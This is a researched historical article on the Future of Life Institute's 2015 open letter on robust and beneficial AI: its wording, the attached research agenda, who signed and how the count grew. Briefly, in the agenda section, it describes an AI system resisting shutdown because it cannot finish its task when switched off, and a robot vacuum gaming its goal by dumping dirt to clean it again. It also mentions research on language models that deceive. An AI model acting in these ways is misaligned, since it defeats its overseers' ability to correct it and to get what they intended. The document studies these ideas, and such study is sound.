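# Who signed the 2015 open letter on robust and beneficial AI, and what their signatures meant

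## The letter and what its text asked of signers

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* is a four-paragraph open letter whose signers recommend more research on making artificial intelligence (AI) reliable and useful to society. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, released it in January 2015 with a longer research agenda attached. Leading AI academics, the founders of the company DeepMind, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking signed it, and thousands of members of the public later did the same. Several news outlets reported the signatures as a warning about machines that could escape human control. The letter's wording is the first evidence of whether the signers gave such a warning.

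### From the warnings of 2014 to the letter

FLI was founded in 2014. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* lists its founders as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, MIT physicist Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. Hawking and Musk sat on its scientific advisory board. The University of Washington's *UW’s Calo, Weld advocate research for ‘robust, beneficial’ artificial intelligence* (2015) described FLI as a volunteer organisation that aimed to reduce existential risks and was focusing on human-level AI.

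An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a catastrophe that left survivors but no chance of rebuilding civilisation. AI might pose such a risk through superintelligence, a machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. People who worry about this reason that humans might be unable to correct or switch off a machine that outwitted them, so a mistake in its goals could become permanent. Some also take seriously an "intelligence explosion", in which a system that can improve its own design gets better at making improvements and quickly pulls far ahead.

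Hawking and Musk had both publicly warned about AI in 2014. In May, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence'* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They also complained, in a passage reproduced by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that little serious research on the matter was being done outside a few small non-profits, including FLI. On 24 October, Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quoted him as increasingly inclined to want "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". In December, the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quoted Hawking as saying that full artificial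 intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

A few weeks later FLI brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a closed conference from 2 to 5 January 2015. About 70 researchers attended, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on the economic impact of AI, how and when people might create human-level AI, and law and ethics. Musk spoke at another session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". In *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds*, McMillan (2015) thought it remarkable that a man of Musk's standing would address a conference on AI ethics, "long the domain of obscure academics".

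One participant wrote on the Future of Humanity Institute's site (2015) that the organisers wanted a list of promising research directions and that the letter circulated among the participants. FLI kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission. Some speakers later posted their slides, but outsiders cannot reconstruct what participants said to one another about the letter's wording, so the text itself is firmer evidence.

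FLI made the letter public on Sunday 11 January, the date of both its own announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), and *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Bloomberg gave 12 January, when much of the press picked up the story. FLI's current web page shows 28 October 2015, the date of the page rather than the release. At the end of the year, *AI Magazine*, the journal of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), printed the letter under the names of Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues (2015). The wording matches CSER's January copy, so early and late signers endorsed the same text.

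### What a signer agreed to

The letter's first paragraph briefly recounts the history of the field, from work on "intelligent agents" to recent successes in speech recognition and machine translation, and contains almost nothing to disagree with. It uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences, which implies nothing about consciousness or likeness to humans. The commitments begin in the second paragraph.

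In the letter, the signers agree that AI research is progressing steadily, which the letter calls a "broad consensus". The sentence doesn't specify how fast the research is progressing or what it will lead to. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), then CSER's executive director, wrote that February in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that most experts thought human-level AI was at least decades away, and that it might be centuries away. The sentence is consistent with his view and with a forecast of human-level AI within ten years.

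They also agree that the effect of AI on society is likely to grow, again without saying by how much. The letter calls the potential benefits huge and says that "the eradication of disease and poverty are not unfathomable". It refers to the possible harms only as "pitfalls" and gives no examples.

The third paragraph recommends that researchers try to maximise the benefit of AI to society as well as its capability. This adds an aim without removing any, so a signer can keep building more powerful systems in good conscience. But the letter also says that the field had so far concentrated on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose", and it calls work on beneficial AI a significant expansion of the field. A signer therefore accepts that what AI is for is a question for AI researchers to study. Someone who thought the field should supply tools and leave their use to others would have had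 reason to hesitate.

The next clause, "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", is the letter's best known and contains its only "must". It follows a colon and explains "robust and beneficial". An engineer who designs brakes would readily agree to it, while a reader thinking of superintelligence would see in it the entire problem of controlling a machine more intelligent than its makers. The clause also doesn't specify who "we" are, though a programmer, a paying customer and the public may want quite different things from the same system.

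Last, the signers declare that such research is important and timely, and that researchers already have "concrete research directions" to pursue. Some people disputed this claim. In December 2015, *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015) answered a report by Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. By their account, he had called the promoters of beneficial AI Luddites and had argued that studying long-term AI safety was unnecessary and might cost the field funding. They argued for starting early because the hardest questions may take decades to answer, so it is prudent to begin well before anyone needs the answers. A signer need not accept that argument, since some of the problems, such as self-driving cars that behave unexpectedly, already existed.

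The letter is short and does not contain the words "risk", "danger", "safety", "extinction" or "superintelligence". It gives no probabilities or dates. It comes closest to mentioning the far future when it names a forerunner, the AAAI's 2008–09 Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, and a subgroup of that panel had reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". The signers do not call for a pause in research or for regulation. The letter mentions law only as one of the disciplines, along with economics and philosophy, that the research should draw on. Musk had spoken of regulatory oversight in October, so the letter he signed in January was weaker than his own earlier remarks.

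The letter also recommends "expanded research" without addressing the recommendation to anyone or specifying a sum of money, a funder or a deadline. Signers do not commit themselves or their employers to anything, so the head of a company could sign without changing its research budget.

Much of the first coverage misdescribed the letter. CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015) said that it "pledges to safely and carefully coordinate progress in the field", but the text contains no pledge and does not mention coordination. BBC News ran the headline "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", and Popular Science called the BBC's version a falsehood. Gizmodo said the signers were pushing for "responsible AI oversight", which the letter does not mention, but correctly added that they were not calling for a ban.

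Cecilia Tilli, a signer who had been in Puerto Rico, summarized the letter as three claims in her Slate article *Striking the Balance on Artificial Intelligence*. She wrote that the field's foremost goal was to build systems that act at or above human level, and that AI "can also be extremely damaging". Neither statement is in the letter. She may well have believed both when she signed, but nobody can infer from another person's signature that they believed them too.

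### The research agenda behind the letter

AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) makes a different mistake. It attributes concerns about indiscriminate automatic weapons, liability for self-driving cars and loss of control over AI to the letter, but all three come from the attachment, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015). Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook, drafted the attachment with Daniel Dewey and Tegmark, and many others commented on it.

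Its larger part concerns problems that were already near. The drafters ask which jobs machines will take over first and how the law should treat accidents involving self-driving cars. On autonomous weapons they pose questions, among them whether anyone could define and enforce a ban, and they do not recommend one. For computer scientists they divide robustness into four problems:

- Verification asks whether a system meets its formal specification ("Did I build the system right?").
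- Validity asks whether a system that meets its specification still behaves badly ("Did I build the right system?").
- Security concerns manipulation by outsiders.
- Control concerns whether people can still correct a system once it is running.

Their example of failed validity comes from Russell's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and able to empty its own container, will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. Its specified goal should have been a clean floor. The robot does what its makers asked but not what they wanted, which gives the letter's "must" a meaning that doesn't require superintelligence.

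The long-term part considers the same four problems for much more capable systems. It argues that if there is a non-negligible probability that researchers will build machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, some additional research is worth doing now. It compares this to home insurance, which a family buys even if it thinks a fire is unlikely. It then describes how a system pursuing almost any task may have reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot finish the task once it is off, and suggests research on "corrigible" systems that would not resist. Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion appear only near the end. The sentence about powerful systems that "would threaten humanity" is a quotation from the framing paper of a Stanford study, and the next sentence is a question: "Are such dystopic outcomes possible?"

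Some people close to the project implied that signers endorsed the whole of the attached research document. On the forum LessWrong, *Research priorities for artificial intelligence* introduced the letter as something to sign in support of the document. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), the version published in *AI Magazine*, refers to nearly 7,000 signatures "in support of the research priorities outlined here". The letter's own wording is more cautious. It says that the attachment "gives many examples" of suitable research, and the attachment describes its list as by no means exhaustive. A signer could agree that the list contains many good examples while thinking some of them poor. The note on a later online copy of the article (2016) likewise describes it as giving examples of the type of research the letter advocates.

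The dates also support the looser reading. The letter's wording stayed fixed while the attachment kept changing. The January version bears the note "Last updated January 23, 2015", twelve days after the release. The magazine version adds a question about whether autonomous weapons would become the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists, and a conclusion in which Russell and colleagues reject the label "anti-AI" and declare it "the duty of AI researchers to ensure that the future impact is beneficial". The letter contains no such obligation, and people who signed in the first days could not have agreed to a sentence that appeared only later.

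### What would contradict a signature

A signer would contradict the letter by saying that AI research had stalled or that its effect on society would shrink, but few people in the field were ever likely to say either. The more relevant contradiction would be a statement that research on robust and beneficial AI as a whole is a waste of effort or can wait. A signer who calls work on superintelligence premature but supports work on verifying the software of self-driving cars does not contradict the letter, nor does one who thinks the entire long-term half of the priorities document is mistaken.

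Conduct is harder to judge because the signers did not promise to do anything, so a signer who does none of the recommended research breaks no commitment. A signer who campaigned against funding for this research, or closed a group doing it because they thought the work had no value, would be acting against the recommendation. Releasing a system known to ignore its users' wishes is hard to reconcile with "must do what we want them to do", though its maker could reply that the clause describes the aim of a research programme and does not set a condition for release.

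Signing the letter is therefore compatible with a wide range of later behaviour. A signer could found a company to build human-level AI, oppose regulation, refuse to sign any further letter and call talk of extinction far-fetched. Russell and Tegmark themselves wrote that the goal was "not to slow down AI research". Another signer could put the chance of extinction at one in two and demand a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Tegmark had wanted common ground between people with such opposed views, and because they could all sign the text, a signature does not show which view a signer held. A signer who dismissed the research years later may only have changed his mind, since his signature shows what he was willing to endorse in January 2015.

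## Who signed: researchers, companies, entrepreneurs and famous scientists

People with opposed views could sign the letter, so it matters who did. Two published lists give the names and positions of early signers. The Future of Life Institute's web page lists 86 people under the heading "Prominent Signatories". *AI Magazine* listed 112 when it printed the letter in its Winter 2015 issue, and its editor called them the earliest signers.

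The first 85 names, from Stuart Russell to Christopher Bishop of Microsoft Research, are the same and in the same order on both lists. FLI's page ends with one more, Jen-Hsun Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. The magazine's list leaves out Huang but has 27 others, from Vernor Vinge, a retired computer scientist who also wrote science fiction, to Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale. Together the lists identify 113 people.

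Anyone who checks only one list will make mistakes. FLI's list omits Max Tegmark, who helped draft the letter and is FLI's contact for questions about it, and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics. The magazine's list includes both.

The counts below describe only the people FLI and the magazine named, and neither list is representative of the signers as a whole. FLI picked people it thought prominent from a full list of thousands.

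### Sorting the published names

The table sorts the 113 people by the description beside each name. Anyone whose description mentions an organisation concerned with existential risk is counted under that heading, whatever else the person did. The four such organisations are FLI, CSER, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to make very capable AI safe. Of the remaining people, students are counted as students, and everyone else is counted under the first employer or company in the description. People whose descriptions give only a university are sorted by field.

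| Group | On both lists | *AI Magazine* only | FLI's page only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and computing researchers at universities and research institutes | 31 | 1 | 0 | 32 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 12 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Other companies and investors | 17 | 3 | 1 | 21 |
| Organisations concerned with existential risk | 11 | 9 | 0 | 20 |
| Scientists and scholars in other fields | 7 | 9 | 0 | 16 |
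| Students | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Others | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 85 | 27 | 1 | 113 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Geoffrey Hinton's entry reads "University of Toronto and Google Inc.", so he counts as an academic; counting him at Google instead would bring its total to 15. Jaan Tallinn falls under existential risk because his entry lists CSER and FLI as well as Skype. The astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price founded CSER with him, but their entries don't mention it, so they count as scholars in other fields. The six "others" include Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who lists no employer, and the author Sam Harris.

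The lists describe signatories loosely. Many of the descriptions can be checked against *The Future of AI* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's booklet of short biographies for the Puerto Rico meeting. Joscha Bach is listed as "MIT, AI researcher", but his biography describes him as working as an entrepreneur in Berlin. Owain Evans is listed as a doctoral student "in probabilistic computing", but his department at MIT was Linguistics and Philosophy. Neither error changes much, but loose descriptions could shift the table's totals by two or three in either direction.

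The choice of list matters more. On FLI's page, university and institute researchers in AI and computing make up 36% of the names, and people from the existential-risk organisations 13%. In the magazine, the shares are 29% and 18%. Of the magazine's 27 extra people, 18 came from the existential-risk organisations or from fields outside AI, and only one, Vinge, came from a university computer science department. The letter therefore looks more like a statement by the AI profession on FLI's page than in the magazine, whose longer list shows how many of the people around the letter came to AI from elsewhere.

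### The leaders of academic AI

Many of the academics held offices that made them the closest the field had to official representatives. The positions below come from the published lists and the conference biographies.

| Signer | Institution in 2015 | Office or editorship |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | Director of the Center for Intelligent Systems, co-author of the standard textbook |
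| Tom Dietterich | Oregon State | President of AAAI |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | Former president of AAAI, co-chair of its 2008–09 panel on long-term AI futures |
| Bart Selman | Cornell | Co-chair of the same panel |
| Francesca Rossi | Padova, on leave at Harvard | President of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, co-chair of AAAI's committee on the impact and ethics of AI |
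| Tom Mitchell | Carnegie Mellon | Former president of AAAI, chair of the machine learning department |
| Alan Mackworth | British Columbia | Former president of AAAI |
| Leslie Pack Kaelbling | MIT | Founder of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* |
| Michael Wooldridge | Oxford | Head of computer science, chair of the European Coordinating Committee for Artificial Intelligence |
| Toby Walsh | New South Wales and the research centre NICTA | President of the AI Access Foundation |
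| Moshe Vardi | Rice | Editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM* |
| Dan Roth | Illinois | Editor-in-chief of the *Journal of AI Research* |

The sitting president of AAAI and three of his predecessors signed, along with the heads of the main international conference and the European association. Rossi was also Roth's deputy at the *Journal of AI Research*, and Klaus-Dieter Althoff of Hildesheim edited the field's German journal. Their signatures suggest that the people who ran the field's societies and journals considered the letter respectable.

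These offices identify the signers but don't commit their organizations to the letter. *AI Magazine*, which belongs to AAAI, printed the letter under "Letters to the Editor", a section for members' opinions. Neither the letter nor the editor's note says that AAAI as a body endorsed it. Dietterich was AAAI's president, but he signed as a professor.

Signing the letter revealed little about a person's views on superintelligence, as the cases of Horvitz and Selman show. They had chaired the panel that the letter cites as its forerunner, and a subgroup of that panel doubted an intelligence explosion. Both men had long been interested in the social effects of AI, and signing was consistent with that interest whether or not they shared the subgroup's doubts.

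The academics also came from competing traditions within AI. Yann LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio led the revival of neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical connections. By then, neural networks were producing the field's best results in recognising speech and images. Rossi worked on constraint reasoning, in which a program searches for solutions that satisfy explicit rules. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College started with logic and moved around 2000 to systems modelled on the brain. Andrew Davison, also at Imperial, was a professor of robot vision. David Parkes, who ran computer science at Harvard, did research that overlapped with economics.

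Most of the universities listed are American or British, with a few in Canada, continental Europe and Australia. Neither list includes a university in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

### Google, DeepMind and other companies

Google had more people among the published names than any other employer. Seven worked at DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought a year earlier: the founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and the researchers Laurent Orseau, Dominik Grewe, Trevor Back and Tom Schaul. The lists describe Hassabis only as a co-founder of DeepMind, but by January 2015 he was also a vice president at Google and led its work on general AI.

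Two of the DeepMind signers had researched very capable machines. Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines. According to his biography, Orseau aimed "to build a practical theory of artificial general intelligence", meaning a system able to handle any intellectual task. The table lists them as company employees, but their research was closely related to the long-term half of the priorities document.

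The seven signers from the rest of Google brought the company's total to fourteen, but not all seven were AI researchers. Peter Norvig directed research there and had written the standard textbook with Russell. Ilya Sutskever, who had done his doctorate under Hinton, worked on neural networks, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Vincent Vanhoucke were also AI researchers. Boris Debic gave his title as Chief History Officer. Steve Crossan ran Google's social impact work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Charina Choi ran its executive communications for research.

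Other large companies had one or two signatories each. LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, was the only one from Facebook. Horvitz and Bishop worked at Microsoft. Guruduth Banavar, who was in charge of cognitive computing, and Grady Booch worked at IBM. No signatory is listed as working for Amazon or the Chinese search company Baidu.

Smaller AI companies often had two signatories. Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of Vicarious, both signed, as did Babak Hodjat and Antoine Blondeau of Sentient Technologies. Michael Witbrock of Cycorp and Richard Mallah, who directed analytics at Cambridge Semantics, also signed. The table lists Oren Etzioni with the researchers because the Allen Institute for AI, which he ran, was a research institute, though he gave his title as chief executive.

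The signers listed their employers but signed as individuals. The chief executives of Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM are not on either list. The signers from those companies worked in research and could speak for a laboratory's interests but did not set the company's budget.

Huang is the exception, because he ran a large public company whose chips were becoming the standard equipment for training neural networks. It is unclear when he signed. The magazine does not list him among the earliest signers, and he is last on FLI's page, which refers to more signatures than the magazine had counted when it went to press. He probably signed, or FLI confirmed his signature, after the magazine copied the list. Neither list shows that he signed in January.

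### Entrepreneurs and scientists from outside AI

The entrepreneurs best known to the public were Musk and Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple. The others belonged to a fairly tight circle. Luke Nosek had co-founded PayPal and then the venture capital firm Founders Fund, where Aaron VanDevender was chief scientist. Phoenix of Vicarious had been an entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund. JB Straubel, whose name appears only in the magazine, was a co-founder of Musk's Tesla. A few invitations would have been enough to collect all of these names, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of signatures from unconnected people.

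Among the scientists, Hawking had a research post in theoretical physics at Cambridge, and Rees was an emeritus professor of cosmology there. Wilczek was a professor of physics at MIT, and the geneticist George Church gave his affiliation as "Harvard & MIT". The University of Georgia's *AI Newsletter* (2015) pointed out that Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, who wrote the 2014 article warning against complacency about intelligent machines, had all signed. Russell was the only AI researcher of the four.

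The press gave the outsiders more weight than they had on the lists. Gizmodo's report opened with Hawking and Musk. Even the University of Washington mentioned both men when it announced that its own professors Ryan Calo and Daniel Weld had signed. Hawking and Musk were 2 of the 113 people listed. The others included the president of AAAI, and 66 of them were either AI and computing researchers at universities and institutes or people who worked for companies and investors.

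Hawking's signature is good evidence of what he was willing to endorse, and he understood the general argument as well as anyone. But it doesn't support the letter's claim of a "broad consensus" about the state of AI research. The signatures of Mitchell and Kaelbling count for much more there, because both researchers were in a position to know whether the claim was true.

Some signers came from the social sciences and humanities, and the letter calls for research in their subjects. Calo was a law professor who specialised in robotics. Heather Roff Perkins, at Denver, worked on international ethics and autonomous weapons. James Moor of Dartmouth had helped to found computer ethics with a 1985 paper, and Wallach had co-written *Moral Machines*, a book on teaching robots right from wrong. Erik Brynjolfsson directed MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, and Ajay Agrawal taught entrepreneurship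 at Toronto. Like the computer scientists who signed, they were experts on part of the agenda and stood to gain from it, since more money for interdisciplinary research on AI would go partly to people like them.

### People already working on AI risk

Twenty of the published names belong to the existential-risk organisations. Seven came from the Future of Humanity Institute, led by Nick Bostrom, who had published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. They included Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong, Toby Ord and Daniel Dewey, who helped draft the letter. Five were at MIRI: its director Luke Muehlhauser, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the researchers Katja Grace, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, also signed. The remaining seven were Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, the five founders of FLI, and FLI researcher János Kramár.

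Not all the signatories worked on AI. Soares studied how to design agents that people can correct, and Fallenstein studied the mathematics of programs that reason about their own successors. Grace collected evidence on how fast algorithms improve. But Ord's biography describes research on population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of future people. Among FLI's founders, Anthony Aguirre was a cosmologist, and Meia Chita-Tegmark did research on autism.

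The heading also leaves out people in universities and companies who had taken up the same questions. Bill Hibbard, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Nick Hay, a doctoral student of Russell's, had a long-standing interest in machines that "robustly learn to share our values". Legg, whose thesis is mentioned above, is another example. Staff also moved between the groups. Dewey and Soares had both worked at Google before they joined non-profits.

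So at least 20 signers already took the risks of superintelligence seriously, but even on a generous count they would be a minority of the published names.

### Students who later became prominent

Five of the published signatories were doctoral students. Hay and Paul Christiano were at Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, and Evans was at MIT. Christiano worked on the theory of algorithms and had won best-paper awards for it, and Steinhardt worked on machine learning. The fifth, Viktoriya Krakovna, was finishing a doctorate in statistics at Harvard, but the table lists her under FLI because she co-founded it.

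Hardly anyone outside the conference would have recognised these names in January 2015. Christiano later led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley, and Evans became known for experiments on how language models generalise and deceive. In hindsight they look like some of the most significant signers, but a historian who uses the list as evidence of opinion in 2015 should give their signatures the same weight as other students'.

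FLI nevertheless lists Steinhardt, Hay and Christiano under "Prominent Signatories". Steinhardt is 34th on the list, ahead of Musk at 37th and Hawking at 46th.

### Whether the order shows who signed first

The editor of *AI Magazine* introduced the names as the earliest signers, "reproduced in order and as they signed". Taken literally, that would mean Russell signed first and a Stanford student signed before Musk, but the order of the names makes this hard to believe.

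The top of the list is ordered by rank and employer. Russell and the leaders of the AI societies come first, then DeepMind's three founders, then the two founders of Vicarious. The five entrepreneurs and investors from Tallinn to VanDevender are listed together, as are the five people from MIRI and, a little further down, four from the Future of Humanity Institute. Colleagues might well have signed within minutes of one another, but independent signatures would be unlikely to arrive in order of seniority too, so someone probably arranged the names. The order suits FLI's announcement of 11 January, in which Galef presented the signers as "top AI researchers from industry and academia", a description that fits the first thirty names.

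A CSER report from 11 January allows a partial check on whether the magazine's list is in order of signing. CSER reported that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed, and named about twenty of them. All of those named are in the first 48 places on the list except Tegmark, who is 100th. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Russell, Tegmark and Dewey first drafted both the letter and the priorities document. If the list is chronological, one of the three signed first, another 54th and Tegmark 100th.

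George Dvorsky's place on the list makes it even less likely that the names appear in the order people signed. Dvorsky, who wrote Gizmodo's report, is 82nd, and he said he was among the hundreds who had signed since FLI posted the letter. If the order were chronological, Tegmark would have signed only after a reporter had found the letter on the web and signed it. That is just possible, since the letter went public on the same day that CSER named Tegmark, but it would be strange, because his own institute was collecting the signatures.

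In the editor's defence, seven of the first eight names belong to members of the scientific committee that organised the Puerto Rico meeting, according to the Future of Life Institute's conference page. Organisers would naturally sign early, but this explanation fails for Tegmark, who was also on the committee.

The names from 58th to 85th are no longer grouped. DeepMind employees stand 58th, 65th and 68th, and the two men from Sentient Technologies are four places apart. Nobody in this stretch had been in Puerto Rico, while 25 of the last 27 people on the magazine's list had. FLI probably arranged the first 57 names by hand, placed participants and associates at the end, and then added well-known people between them as their signatures arrived. The middle stretch may therefore be in order of signing, which fits Dvorsky's position, but no one involved has confirmed this reconstruction.

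The editor may have used "in order" to mean only the order of FLI's list, and "as they signed" to mean only that the magazine kept each person's own description. But somebody at FLI probably tidied the descriptions, since nearly all the staff of the Future of Humanity Institute appear as "Future of Humanity Institute researcher (Oxford Martin School)", including Cecilia Tilli, whose biography calls her a project manager.

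The list is therefore not evidence that LeCun signed before Bengio, or that Hawking's example persuaded the people listed below him. The people CSER named had signed by 11 January, and the University of Washington's announcement shows that Calo and Weld had signed by 14 January. For most of the others listed, the list shows only that they signed before the magazine went to press.

### Signers with ties to FLI

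At least 13 of the 113 held a position at FLI. All five founders signed, as did Kramár and Mallah, whose biography calls him a member of FLI. Six more sat on its scientific advisory board. Gizmodo named Hawking, Musk, Rees, Church and Bostrom as board members, and the University of Georgia's newsletter named Russell. Gizmodo gave only examples, so other signatories may also have been on the board.

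Few of these ties appear in the lists. Of the 13 people, 8 are on FLI's page, and only Tallinn's entry mentions FLI. Russell appears as a Berkeley professor and Musk as "SpaceX, Tesla Motors". The magazine shows the ties of 6 of the 13, mainly because it includes the founders whom FLI left off its own page. The ties weren't hidden, since the board's membership was public and reporters mentioned it within days. But someone relying on the page would mistake several people with a stake in the organisation for independent endorsers.

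Serving on the conference committee was a looser connection to FLI. All eleven members signed, and the sources mention no FLI post for nine of them: Brynjolfsson, Hassabis, Horvitz, Legg, Norvig, Rossi, Selman, Shanahan and Suleyman. Including these nine, 22 signers, about a fifth of the published names, held a position at FLI or helped organise its meeting.

Some of the signers also had financial ties to one another. Tallinn, FLI and CSER jointly paid for the conference, and Tallinn also donated to the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, whose staff supplied a dozen signatures. Musk, an adviser to both FLI and CSER, gave FLI $10 million for research grants soon after the letter came out.

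The signatories from existential-risk organisations mostly had close ties to FLI, but this was much less true of the academics. Eight of the twelve in the table of offices had neither a known post at FLI nor a place on the committee: Dietterich, Mitchell, Mackworth, Kaelbling, Wooldridge, Walsh, Vardi and Roth. Dietterich and Mitchell did attend the Puerto Rico meeting, so FLI had a chance to persuade them. LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Etzioni held no such position either. Without the 22 insiders, the published names would still include the president of AAAI and the three best-known researchers in neural networks.

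### Notable absences

Andrew Ng, Ray Kurzweil, Bill Gates, Rodney Brooks, Richard Sutton and Sam Altman are on neither list, though readers might expect to find them there. Any of them may have signed through the public form, in which case the full list would include them. FLI had a motive to display famous signers, so the absence of Gates, for example, is some evidence that he had not signed, but it is weak because FLI's page also omits Wilczek and Tegmark, who certainly had.

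Gates is the clearest example of why a missing name should not be taken as disagreement. When asked in early 2015 about the threat from machine superintelligence, he put himself "in the camp that is concerned" and agreed with Musk. The Georgia newsletter quotes this separately from its account of the letter and does not call him a signer. If he did not sign, it was probably not because he disagreed with the text.

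Of the people who did not sign, Brooks, a roboticist and the founder of Rethink Robotics, is the one whose views are easiest to mistake for a refusal. He wrote in a November 2014 post that AI was a tool and not a threat. The following July, Euronews (2015) cited the post as a sign that not all roboticists would support a different open letter, which called for a ban on autonomous weapons. The post predates both letters, so it cannot be a comment on either. It also doesn't conflict with the January letter, which never calls AI a threat. Someone who regards AI as a tool could easily want it to do what its users intend. There is no record of FLI asking Brooks to sign or of his declining.

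Sutton, a professor at Alberta, had done much to create reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. His absence is the hardest to explain by a lack of involvement in the project, because he gave one of the opening talks in Puerto Rico, on human-level AI, and sat on a panel the next day. Two other speakers, the MIT researcher Andrew McAfee and the law professor David Vladeck, are also missing from both lists. They may have declined, signed later without FLI featuring them, or not got round to it.

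There is even less evidence about the other three. Ng was chief scientist at Baidu, and Kurzweil, who had popularised the idea of a coming "singularity", worked at Google. Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and OpenAI did not yet exist. His absence stands out only because of what he did later, and in January 2015 FLI had no particular reason to group him with Hassabis.

Finding one of these names on the full list would not quite prove that the person signed either, since anyone can type a famous name into a web form. According to its page for the full list, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) marks a signature as verified when it has been in direct contact with the person or can point to a public declaration of signing. Every other published signature passes an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by FLI's staff. These are FLI's current rules, and it is unclear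 whether they applied when the signatures came in during 2015. An unverified signature in the name of Bill Gates, for example, would need confirmation from a second source.

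## How the count grew from dozens to thousands

The 113 published names are about 1% of the 11,251 signatures that FLI's page now shows. Most of the other signers added their names within a few weeks of the letter's release, through a web form open to anyone.

### Dating the totals

CSER reported more than 70 signatures on Sunday 11 January 2015, the day of the release. Early on Monday afternoon, Griffin (2015) reported hundreds in The Independent, in *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers*, and said that anyone could sign. The Guardian reported more than 150 that month. Gizmodo (a few days after the release) and the University of Washington (on 14 January) both wrote "hundreds", which is too vague to calculate a daily rate.

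The first round figure, more than 1,000 signers, is harder to date. CIO reported it in *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, but the page has no date. The article came out before 1 February, when Galef (2015) listed it among FLI's press coverage in *January 2015 Newsletter*. Galef also listed it on FLI's announcement of 11 January, but he must have added to that list later, because it includes The Independent's report of 12 January. The CIO article therefore appeared between 12 January and 1 February, and probably after the 14th if the University of Washington's count of "hundreds" was up to date.

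The University of Georgia's *Super-AI years away, if ever, but people still worry* (2015) put the total at over 6,000. It appeared in a newsletter labelled only "Winter 2015". It was written after Musk's mid-January gift to FLI, and when the institute's director still expected a student to defend his thesis "sometime in March". It therefore probably dates from late January or February, and almost certainly from before the end of March.

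*AI Magazine* put the count at "nearly 7,000" at press time. AAAI dates that issue 31 December 2015, so the editor must have taken the figure from FLI some weeks or months earlier. By 10 February 2016, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had changed "nearly 7000" to "over 8,000" in the online copy of their article.

| Date | Total | Source | New signatures per day since the previous usable figure |
|---|---|---|---|
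| 11 January 2015 | Over 70 | CSER | – |
| January 2015 | Over 150 | The Guardian | – |
| 12–14 January 2015 | "Hundreds" | Griffin, University of Washington | – |
| By 1 February 2015 | Over 1,000 | CIO | 44 or more |
| By March 2015 | Over 6,000 | University of Georgia | About 60 or more |
| Late 2015 | Nearly 7,000 | *AI Magazine* | 3 to 6 |
| 10 February 2016 | Over 8,000 | Russell, Dewey and Tegmark | 8 to 24 |
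| September 2026 | 11,251 | Future of Life Institute | Fewer than 1 |

The rates are rough because most totals are minimums and some dates are ranges. The first two rates assume the latest possible date for the later total, so the true rates were probably higher. For example, if the Georgia newsletter went out at the end of February, the letter had gained more than 120 signatures a day since its release. The ranges for late 2015 and early 2016 assume that the magazine's figure dates from between the end of September and the end of December.

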